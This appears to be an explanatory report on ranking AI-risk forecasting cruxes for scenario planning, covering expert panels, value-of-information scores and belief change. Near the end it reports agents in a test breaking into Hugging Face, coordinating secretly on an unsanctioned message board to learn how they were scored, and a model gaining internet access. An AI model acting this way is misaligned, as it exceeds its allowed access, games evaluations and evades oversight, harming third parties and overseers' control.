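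Questions that score zero are just as useful. The groups' median probabilities differed most on mandatory testing, which the concerned group gave an 80 per cent chance and the sceptics 10 per cent. The median member of each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe whichever way that question resolved, though a workshop would probably have rated it highly uncertain. Testing could still affect safety despite its zero score, because a law's own effect and its value as a warning sign could cancel out. Economic growth also scored zero. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, or thought that 4 per cent growth would not be very surprising, since the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

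VOI also doesn't show which way beliefs would change. The highest score in the concerned group, 8.93 per cent, was for a question with a later date, which asked whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in a year by 2070. Across both groups, ten participants would be more worried if this happened, eight would be less worried, and four would be unmoved. Some thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. Planners who used growth as an axis would have to choose which of these worlds to describe, or write scenarios for both.

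### Red flags and green flags

Rosenberg and colleagues separately list red flags, which are dramatic events that would greatly raise a group's forecast of catastrophe if they happened, however unlikely that is. Green flags are events that would greatly lower the forecast.

One of the sceptics' red flags, a pair of AI disasters with the second larger than the first, scored only 0.01 per cent of the maximum. This is partly because they gave it a low probability. But a sceptic who held exactly the group's median forecasts would score about 0.7 per cent, so the result also depends on how individuals combined their three forecasts.

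For the concerned group, war between major powers was a red flag that would raise the median forecast to 40 per cent. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem, accepted by most people who had studied it carefully, was a green flag that would lower it to 2 per cent. The group gave the war an 11.5 per cent chance and the solution a 5 per cent chance, high enough for both to be among its top five questions by VOI as well. The sceptics also gave the solution a 5 per cent chance, but it would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast.

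The researchers also calculated a variation on VOI that kept the sceptics' forecasts of catastrophe but used the concerned group's probabilities for the events. This made the sceptics' median VOI for the METR question about 120 times larger and moved the question from eighth place to second. The hour-long version of the question about two disasters moved from ninth to fifth. If the concerned group is right about how likely these events are, the sceptics should expect to change their minds much more than they do now. Planners can use this calculation to identify red flags that deserve a scenario even though one camp considers them too unlikely to discuss.

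### Very low starting forecasts

No question can much change the beliefs of someone who is already almost certain. The maximum value of information (VOI), from a question that would settle the matter completely, is 0.24 for a person who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance but only 0.0034 for a sceptic who gives it 0.1 per cent. The concerned group's best question for 2030 had a median VOI of 0.0064, nearly twice that sceptic's maximum. Ranking questions by raw VOI across both groups would therefore in effect ignore the sceptics.

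McCaslin and colleagues prefer percent of maximum partly because it does not penalise people with low starting forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they consider a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent. The logarithms alone do not produce that ranking, since D is nearly nine times larger for the second change. Dividing each D by its maximum, as percent of maximum does, reverses the order, giving 4.9 per cent for the first change and 0.8 per cent for the second.

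The correction can also make a tiny change look important. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent may not affect any of a ministry's decisions, so decision value needs a separate test. Planners should keep the actual forecasts next to the scores. Consistency also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1 per cent can't give a 10 per cent chance to an event that would raise their forecast above 1 per cent.

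### Imputed and inconsistent forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated P(U | not C) instead of asking for it, which saved time but could magnify errors in P(U | C). If C has an 80 per cent chance of happening, an error of one percentage point in P(U | C) changes the calculated figure by four points, compared with a quarter of a point if C has a 20 per cent chance. When a crux is likely to happen, planners can ask for both conditional forecasts directly and then check that they are consistent.

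The researchers dropped 13 of the 647 sets of forecasts. Six remained contradictory, and seven implied a probability of exactly zero or 100 per cent if the event didn't happen. Four of the 13 concerned the question about superforecasters changing their minds, which ranked first among the sceptics.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends keeping inconsistent forecasts. In its example, someone starts at 10 per cent, thinks through a related question, and finds that their answers imply 13 per cent. The post counts the question as informative because thinking about it changed their mind. That is a good reason to show people the inconsistency, but it should not count towards a crux's score. Suppose the person now says 13 per cent whether or not the crux event happens. The formula would compare both answers with the old 10 per cent and give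 the crux 1.4 per cent of the maximum score, slightly more than the METR question scored with the concerned group, even though learning the outcome would not change the person's forecast. Planners should ask for a revised starting forecast first and calculate the score from that.

### Hasty forecasts and small groups

Most of the scores come from the ten-minute forecasts. The hour-long round included slightly different versions of three of those questions, and only one had a similar VOD in both rounds.

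| Question | Ten-minute version | Hour-long version |
|---|---|---|
| METR finds dangerous abilities | 5.69% | 5.35% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger | 1.01% | −0.89% |
| The US adopts several of 12 proposed AI policies | −7.10% | 0.05% |

The policy question was the second most divergent crux for 2030 in the short version, but its divergence fell to almost zero in the long version. The long version required five of the policies rather than four, which should have made the event less likely, but the sceptics' median probability rose from 15 to 50 per cent. The METR result looks fairly solid, but planners shouldn't build an axis on any other ten-minute score without first asking people to reconsider their forecasts.

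Rosenberg and colleagues also tested how much the rankings depended on which 11 people were in each group. They repeatedly drew 11 people at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculated the median VOI. In the concerned group, the alignment researchers question stayed near the top in almost every draw. Among the sceptics, the superforecasters question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but much of the order further down was noise. For example, the sixth-ranked question, the hour-long policy one, beat the seventh only about half the time. Planners can reasonably use numbers like these to sort questions into strong, weak and useless, but not to separate sixth place from seventh.

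With so few people, the choice of average also matters. McCaslin and colleagues used the mean, which a single high score can dominate. Their top question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of bank accounts or elections, got much of its score from one person's strong opinion. They defend the mean by arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction. The median has the opposite fault, since it can be zero even when almost half the group would learn a lot. It makes sense to look at both and then at the individual scores.

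VOI measures the changes people expect to make, which may differ from the changes they actually make, and a larger sample would not fix this. The concerned group often expected policy measures to have little effect on their forecasts. Yet during the project, three of its members lowered their forecasts because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, or because they had thought more about regulation. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason. These participants were reacting to more than the specific policies in the questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that a low score for a policy question is weak evidence that real political change would not alter people's forecasts.

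### What a single probability leaves out

All these scores are built from single probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three faces visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Based on the visible faces, a third is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But only one face in six definitely has a star, and as many as four in six could have one. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

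Lohn applies this to the groups' starting forecasts of 25 and 0.1 per cent. An expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A forecast of 25 per cent could therefore stand for 0.25, 0.75 and no ignorance, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The two groups could even agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe:

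| | Certainty it will happen | Certainty it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for them. If they were right, the groups would be arguing about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. The VOD formula would give the same value for their present disagreement as if they disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

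Conditional forecasts provide some of the information that a single probability leaves out. Two people may both say 25 per cent, but learning the answer to a crux might move one to 5 or 60 and the other only to 24 or 26. The first person's view is much less settled, and VOI measures that difference. However, VOI can only be scored for questions that somebody has thought to ask, and much of the ignorance about AI in 2100 probably concerns things nobody has listed.

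Lohn's alternative also has problems, several of which the brief acknowledges. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one standard rule for combining their forecasts gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2 per cent, while another gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32 per cent and a Plausibility of 100 per cent. Experts also have less practice at estimating Belief than probability, and nobody can check either kind of estimate against a record of past AI catastrophes.

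Lohn's brief recommends that policymakers ask experts two questions in addition to probabilities, namely how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Planners can ask both about each crux on their shortlist without adding much to the experts' work. If an expert reports almost no evidence either way, a low VOI is a poor reason to drop that crux.

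## Choosing the experts and testing their influence on the result

Cruxes are ranked using forecasts, so the choice of forecasters affects which cruxes appear. Rosenberg and colleagues listed the five questions for 2030 with the highest value of information (VOI) for each group. The concerned group's list was mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' list included lethal technologies, AI interference in an election and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. No question appeared on both lists, although each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A planner who recruited only one group would have found different candidates for axes depending on which group it was.

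The two lists would have overlapped a little if the researchers had ranked questions by percent of maximum instead of raw VOI. Both groups' top five would then have included the METR question about dangerous AI abilities.

### Changing the mix

The table weights the two groups' median scores, as percentages of the maximum, for two imaginary panels that combine the groups in different proportions.

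| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Panel 80% concerned | Panel 80% sceptical | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 2.43 | 0.00 | **1.94** | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.57 | **1.01** | 0.43 |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.99 | **0.90** |

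The mostly concerned panel ranks the alignment researchers question first among the questions for 2030, while the mostly sceptical panel puts the superforecasters question first by a small margin. The METR question leads neither ranking, but it would come first if concerned people made up about 21 to 45 per cent of the panel. It also comes first if the planner scores each question by the lower of its two group scores, which favours questions that would inform both sides.

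This is only a demonstration, because a weighted average of two medians is not the median of a mixed panel. A real team should pool the individual scores and recalculate. Other choices can affect the result as much as the mix of experts. The METR scores in the table come from the hour-long forecasts. In the ten-minute version the question scored 1.74 and 0.05, so under the lower-score rule it would have ranked below the superforecasters question. If the planner allowed later dates, the question about very fast economic growth by 2070 would rank first with both imaginary panels, because it scored 8.93 per cent with the concerned group, although it scored only 0.02 per cent with the sceptics.

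### How recruitment skews a panel

McCaslin and colleagues aimed to interview people from four groups, defined by short or long timelines to transformative AI and high or low estimates of extinction risk. The cutoffs were 30 years and a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. They found experts through snowball sampling, in which contacts suggest further contacts, starting with recommendations from their funders and their own networks. Of the 21 experts they interviewed, 13 put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent and only one put it below 1 per cent. The researchers added three superforecasters to get more low estimates.

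This skew probably affected the questions. Fifteen of the 21 experts named events directly related to alignment as warning signs. Alignment made up 20 per cent of the topic labels on the finished questions, compared with 12 per cent for AI questions on public forecasting sites. Harms caused by AI made up 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent on the public sites. The public questions also had a different purpose, so the choice of experts may not fully explain these differences. McCaslin and colleagues point out that they did not need a representative sample to test an interview method, but representativeness matters more for planners who intend to build scenarios from the answers.

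Recruiting through a different channel can skew the sample in a different way. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* came mainly through posts on X and a newsletter from the website AI Digest. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

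Rosenberg and colleagues balanced their two groups but left out people in between. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in an earlier forecasting tournament, and the researchers looked for concerned participants who would put it above 10 per cent. The median AI expert in that tournament put it at 3 per cent and would probably have fitted neither group. Recruiting from the extremes makes sense for studying a disagreement, but it doesn't show what would change the minds of people in the middle.

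### Profession and point of view

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. Neither group persuaded the other much.

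The results so far give planners little reason to keep only the camp with the better record. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

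In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied, about 10 per cent. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own and that humans could always switch it off. People in the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

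The table gives average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
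| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The whole sample averaged 3.13 on the first statement, which is slight agreement. A panel split equally between safety researchers and academics would average 2.42 and appear to disagree. On the last statement, the mix would hardly change the average. But the safety researchers' averages are rough, because they made up only about 9 per cent of the sample and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research.

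Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the experts surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Field also gave participants a short text to read, and their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could summarise the opposing arguments well and still disagreed with them. A reading list is therefore unlikely to balance a one-sided panel.

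*Introducing LEAP* describes a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. When the researchers compared the expert professions two at a time, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts differed far more. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10 per cent or less.

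Field's results are closer to this than they first appear, because academics and people in industry gave similar answers. The outliers were safety researchers, who have no category of their own in LEAP. Planners who want a range of opinion should therefore ask candidates what they think instead of relying on job titles. A mix of professions may still be useful. LEAP compared forecasts, and an economist and a computer scientist who give the same forecast might think of quite different events that would change it.

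Labels such as "sceptical superforecaster" can also go out of date. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A planner who recruited superforecasters to represent long timelines would therefore have got a slightly earlier median than the experts'. Both dates are much later than the 2030 median among AI Digest's forecasters, even though the AI Digest question described more capable machines.

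None of these projects deliberately varied who was on a panel. A project could do this by running the same Delphi exercise, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers, with several panels chosen to differ. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two lists of cruxes comes from the choice of experts and how much comes from the wording, the interviewers or chance.

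### Errors that both groups make

Even on a well-balanced panel, all the members can be wrong in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. If planners had turned this disagreement into an axis running from 2030 to 2035, all their scenarios would have dated the medal too late.

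The question might never have been selected, because VOI depends on how likely forecasters think an event is, and an event that everyone wrongly dismisses gets a low score from everyone. A hypothetical forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent if AI won gold by 2025 and at 20 per cent if it did not. If that forecaster gave AI the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent chance of winning, the question would score 0.13 per cent of the maximum. It would score 0.43 per cent with the experts' 8.6 per cent chance, and 1.2 per cent at even odds, nearly as much as the METR question scored with the concerned group. The value of discrimination has the same weakness because it also relies on the forecasters' own probabilities.

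Forecasters made similar mistakes on other questions. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

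In a more recent example, participants in the spring 2026 LEAP survey forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Quotas, separate rankings and reruns

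To set quotas by opinion, planners can ask candidates, before inviting them, for their probability for the ultimate question and their expected date for AGI. They can then recruit people for each combination of answers, including the middle of the range, and ask people in every camp to recommend others. This takes time, and some combinations may be hard to fill. McCaslin and colleagues relied on superforecasters for most of their low estimates, so nearly all the sceptics in their study were generalists. Nearly all the concerned participants were specialists, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of opinion from that of training.

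Extra groups also take a lot of time and money. At the average hours worked in the adversarial collaboration, a third group of 11 would have added about 600 hours. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* gives a figure of $1,071,000 over two years for a large standing panel. A small planning team could manage with four or five people per group, but its scores would be noisier.

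Ranking the questions separately for experts and superforecasters takes little extra work once both groups have forecast the same questions. In the trees study, both groups ranked the question about AI shutting people out of bank accounts or elections first for 2030, so changing the panel does not always change the top question. They differed on the question of whether AI systems would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own, which experts ranked second of seven and superforecasters ranked last of eight. A pooled ranking would have hidden this difference. Only four to six experts rated each question, so a planner should check such a contrast with more people before relying on it.

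Planners can also use the lower of the two groups' scores to find questions that inform both sides. But a question that could transform one group's view without changing the other's may still deserve a scenario.

Guessing what members of a missing group would say is risky. McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well to rate the questions on their behalf. For the 2030 questions, these ratings had a strong negative correlation with the real experts' scores. The stand-ins had put the question about AI making purchases in the bottom half, and the experts saw it only because the researchers included one randomly chosen low-rated question as a check.

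Rerunning the ranking with members left out takes even less work, since it needs only a spreadsheet. The superforecasters' average score for the question about bank accounts and elections was 3.55 per cent of the maximum, but one of the eight scored it at 25 per cent. That person gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. Without them, the average falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the question drops from first place to about fifth if the other questions' scores stay the same.

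Random resampling can make this dependence harder to see. When McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly redrew the panel at random, the question still won 83 per cent of its comparisons with other questions. But a random draw of eight from eight people, allowing repeats, leaves out any particular person only about a third of the time. Planners should remove each member in turn, then each whole group, and note which questions fall in the ranking. If a question's position depends on one person, it is worth asking for their reasons, because they may have noticed something the others missed.

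None of this will reveal an error that the whole panel shares, since every rerun uses the same people's probabilities. To test for one, planners can set every event to even odds, keep the panel's forecasts of what would follow from each answer, and see which questions rise sharply in the ranking. Those questions scored badly only because the panel thought the event very unlikely or almost certain.

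They can also compare the panel's dates with a simple extrapolation of the current trend. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat that method, and even the combined forecasts were not clearly better. If the extrapolated date falls outside the panel's range, at least one scenario should use it.

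## Near-term signs and long-run worldviews

Even with a balanced panel and a stable ranking, planners can end up with cruxes that would barely reduce the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the participants' own forecasts implied that resolving one of the best near-term cruxes would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two camps. Planners should keep looking for near-term events to build scenarios on if a better question could have closed more of the gap, but they need another basis for the axes if the camps differ about something that no event before 2030 will settle.

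### What eight weeks of debate changed

Rosenberg and colleagues described the collaboration in full in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so the small rise in their median is weak evidence that the concerned group persuaded them.

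The sceptics' arguments don't explain much of the concerned group's shift either. Three of its members were reacting to politics and regulation, and only one mentioned a substantive point about the risk itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

Small shifts in belief are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. The 2022 tournament also hardly changed either side's views, so the lack of movement is not unique to these 22 people.

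The 5 per cent figure comes from the METR question about dangerous AI abilities. In the pair with the median score, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they found nothing, it would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined probability that evaluators would find the abilities was 22 per cent, so they could expect the gap to narrow by only about one point.

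### Similar totals, different centuries

The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both expected that by 2100 AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

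| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
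| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The wider set of outcomes and the longer period both help bring the groups' thousand-year forecasts close together. The researchers' measure of disagreement, applied to the group medians, is 0.46 for existential catastrophe by 2100, 0.22 for the wider set of outcomes by the same date, and 0.02 for the wider set over a thousand years. Widening the set of outcomes removes about half of the disagreement, and lengthening the period removes nearly all the rest.

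This agreement is fragile, because nobody has shown that people can forecast technology over such periods, and many participants called their own numbers speculative. The medians of 60 and 70 per cent also make the groups look closer than they were, since the sceptics' median was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers. Still, the table suggests that the groups disagree more about when AI might do great harm than about whether it ever will.

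The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but not AI dominance until 2450, for several reasons. They thought some important tasks might still need people, as the slow progress of self-driving cars suggests. Physical skills might take much longer than cognitive ones, and an AI would need them to control physical resources. Companies might also run short of useful training data. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that cost, deliberate choice or something else would prevent its wide use. The concerned group's median was 4 per cent.

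### Why the disagreement lasts

One explanation is that 2030 is too early. Someone who expects AI to overtake humanity in 2450 would learn very little from seven years of progress. But a later date alone would not be enough. On the question about very fast economic growth by 2070, the concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15 to 75 per cent and the sceptics' from 0.1 to 11.2 per cent, so the answer would clearly fit one side's expectations better. Yet the median pair expected the answer to widen their disagreement about catastrophe by about 5 per cent, because people disagreed about what such growth would mean.

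The researchers may also have missed the right cruxes. In follow-up calls, two sceptics said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do, but none of the questions covered this. The researchers also didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that any single question would have done much better, because two people who could name one would probably already disagree less. That is reasonable, but the invented dispute between Alice and Bob about AGI showed that it isn't always true. A crux like theirs requires two people to have opposite expectations about an event but similar views of its consequences, and the questions for 2030 rarely met both conditions.

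Part of the gap may arise because people picture different events, as some forecasters in the trees study may have done. Asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory result that only technically counts. The METR question has this problem. One sceptic pointed out that models might have all three abilities "only barely". A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that the criteria could be read as easy or much harder to meet. On the harder reading, the task would take a team of human engineers, because the most advanced models need specialised hardware.

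Planners can test this explanation by writing a one-page account of exactly what happened and asking both camps for new conditional forecasts. If the forecasts move closer together, the original wording caused part of the gap. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a similar pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted AI's effects under several hypothetical conditions. METR ran it because people still disagree about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply, even as the measurements improve.

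The remaining explanation is that the camps trust different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after a more intelligent species arrived. One participant, Teshi, described the result as two styles of reasoning. People using "default-success" list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while those using "default-failure" list everything that must go right for it to survive.

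A hypothetical calculation shows how much this choice matters. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent chance, its probability is 0.24 per cent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 41 per cent. If one of the five things has definitely gone wrong by 2030, the first forecast rises to only 0.81 per cent, because four unlikely steps remain. If one of the five safeguards has definitely worked by then, the second forecast falls to only 34 per cent. Two people who started with these forecasts would still disagree widely after learning something important.

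The sceptics could summarise most of their opponents' arguments, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post noticed that their summary was missing the default-failure argument, which the concerned group had listed first. The exercise therefore showed that the sceptics knew most of the individual arguments, but not that they had absorbed the way of thinking behind them.

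Other commenters doubted that the two groups had different worldviews. One asked whether the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to history. A third replied that this does not make such theories more reliable, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against them. Rosenberg and colleagues propose asking both camps about an unrelated subject, which would help to show whether their worldviews differ.

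The distance to 2100 and the different standards of argument seem to explain most of the gap. Vague questions probably made it look larger, and someone may still find a much better crux. But the growth question shows that even a clear, dramatic and distant event can fail to bring people's views closer when they disagree about what it means.

### What has happened to the 2023 cruxes

Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI has advanced quickly enough to check several of them now.

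| Question | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptics | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | Apparently met, pending a panel's decision |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | Not clearly met |
| A leading model shows power-seeking through sustained deception of experts | 15% / 5% | Arguable |
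| Developers try to disable or destroy a power-seeking system | 30% / 5% | Behaviour seen, response arguable |
| METR or a similar group finds three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | Not clearly met |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030 | 33% / 19% | Open until 2030 |

The mathematics question listed the Collatz conjecture, David Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, and mathematicians now have a proof of it, produced with AI in November 2026. The criteria also require a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to judge that prompts to an AI system identified the key pieces of the solution. Experts expected such a result much later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI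 would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

AI solving such a problem was a weak crux, despite its importance for mathematics. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20 per cent if it happened and 24 per cent if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.12 and 0.10 per cent. The sceptics had also thought the event twice as likely as the concerned group had, so the event does not show that the concerned group understood AI progress better.

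The coding question depends on the words "reliably" and "bug-free". Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. That figure measures quantity, and engineers still direct and review much of the work. The question also takes its detailed rules from the forecasting website Metaculus, so a large volume of AI-written code can't settle it.

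The conditions in the power-seeking questions are closer to being met. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. One crux requires sustained deception of human experts, and it is unclear whether the agents' secret coordination counts.

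The shutdown question lists autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour, so the break-in probably satisfies its first condition. The question also requires that the developers then try to disable or destroy the system. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause followed a different incident, and a temporary pause affecting several models doesn't clearly meet the second condition.

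The METR question is stricter because it requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. The break-in is relevant, but an account of how agents behaved in one incident is not a finding that models have all three abilities.

The forecasting question can't be settled early, because it compares AI and superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey about when AI will beat superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, which suggests that it had not done so as of February 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

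### Did people change their minds as they had predicted?

The best test would be to ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare them with the changes they predicted in 2023. The nearest substitute is a survey of a different panel by the Forecasting Research Institute, which in spring 2026 repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. Participants used a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

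The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organised debate. Most participants changed their answers little, with 74 per cent staying within one point of their earlier answer.

This shows that generalists' views can move towards those of specialists within months, but it does not show that people update as they predict, because nobody had asked these participants in advance how particular events would change their answers. The scale also measures how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it will be, and the 2023 sceptics already expected powerful AI. A group could therefore raise its estimate of AI's importance by a full point without changing its forecast of catastrophe. The survey closed in May, before the Hugging Face break-in and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

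### Two statements from November 2026

Two statements published on 10 November 2026 show how the same rapid progress can lead people to different expectations. One, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reports its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

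These forecasters had revised their forecasts quickly. Their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had moved their dates only slightly earlier. It also defined a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

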